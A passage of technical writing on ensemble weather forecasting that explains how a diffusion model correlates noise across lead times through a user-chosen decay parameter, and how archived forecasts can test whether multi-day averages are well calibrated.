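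Some forecasting models also leave the link between lead times to a setting. Andrae, Landelius and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Ensemble Weather Forecasting with Diffusion models*, trained a network that jumps directly to any lead time. Drawing new noise for each lead time would give correct marginals but no trajectories. Using the same noise throughout gives smooth paths, but then the state at one time completely determines the state at every other time. As a compromise, they let the noise change gradually:

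z(t + d) = e^(−ρd) z(t) + √(1 − e^(−2ρd)) ν,

where d is the time between two forecasts, ν is new standard normal noise, and ρ controls how quickly the old noise fades. The distribution at each lead time is the same for every ρ. Because training uses only those separate distributions, it cannot determine ρ, and the user has to choose it, much like the correlation in a Gaussian copula. Smooth trajectories are therefore no proof that ρ is right.

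Autocorrelation is an incomplete test of a forecast because it mixes predictable persistence, such as the seasonal cycle, with persistence in the forecast errors. A model could match the predictable part and still get the persistence of the errors wrong.

A utility could use archived forecasts to test an ensemble's seven-day average temperatures. For each past forecast, it would average each member's temperature over the seven days and compare the results with the observed average, using a rank histogram and the CRPS. It would then shuffle the members separately at each lead time and score the averages again. If temperatures on successive days are too weakly correlated in the ensemble, the histogram for the seven-day averages will be U-shaped even when the histograms for single days are flat. ECMWF publishes its learned forecasts for free, so a utility could start an archive without running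 a weather model. It would need to keep the results for AIFS ENS v1 and v2 separate, because the change in training loss may have altered the dependence between days as well as the marginals.
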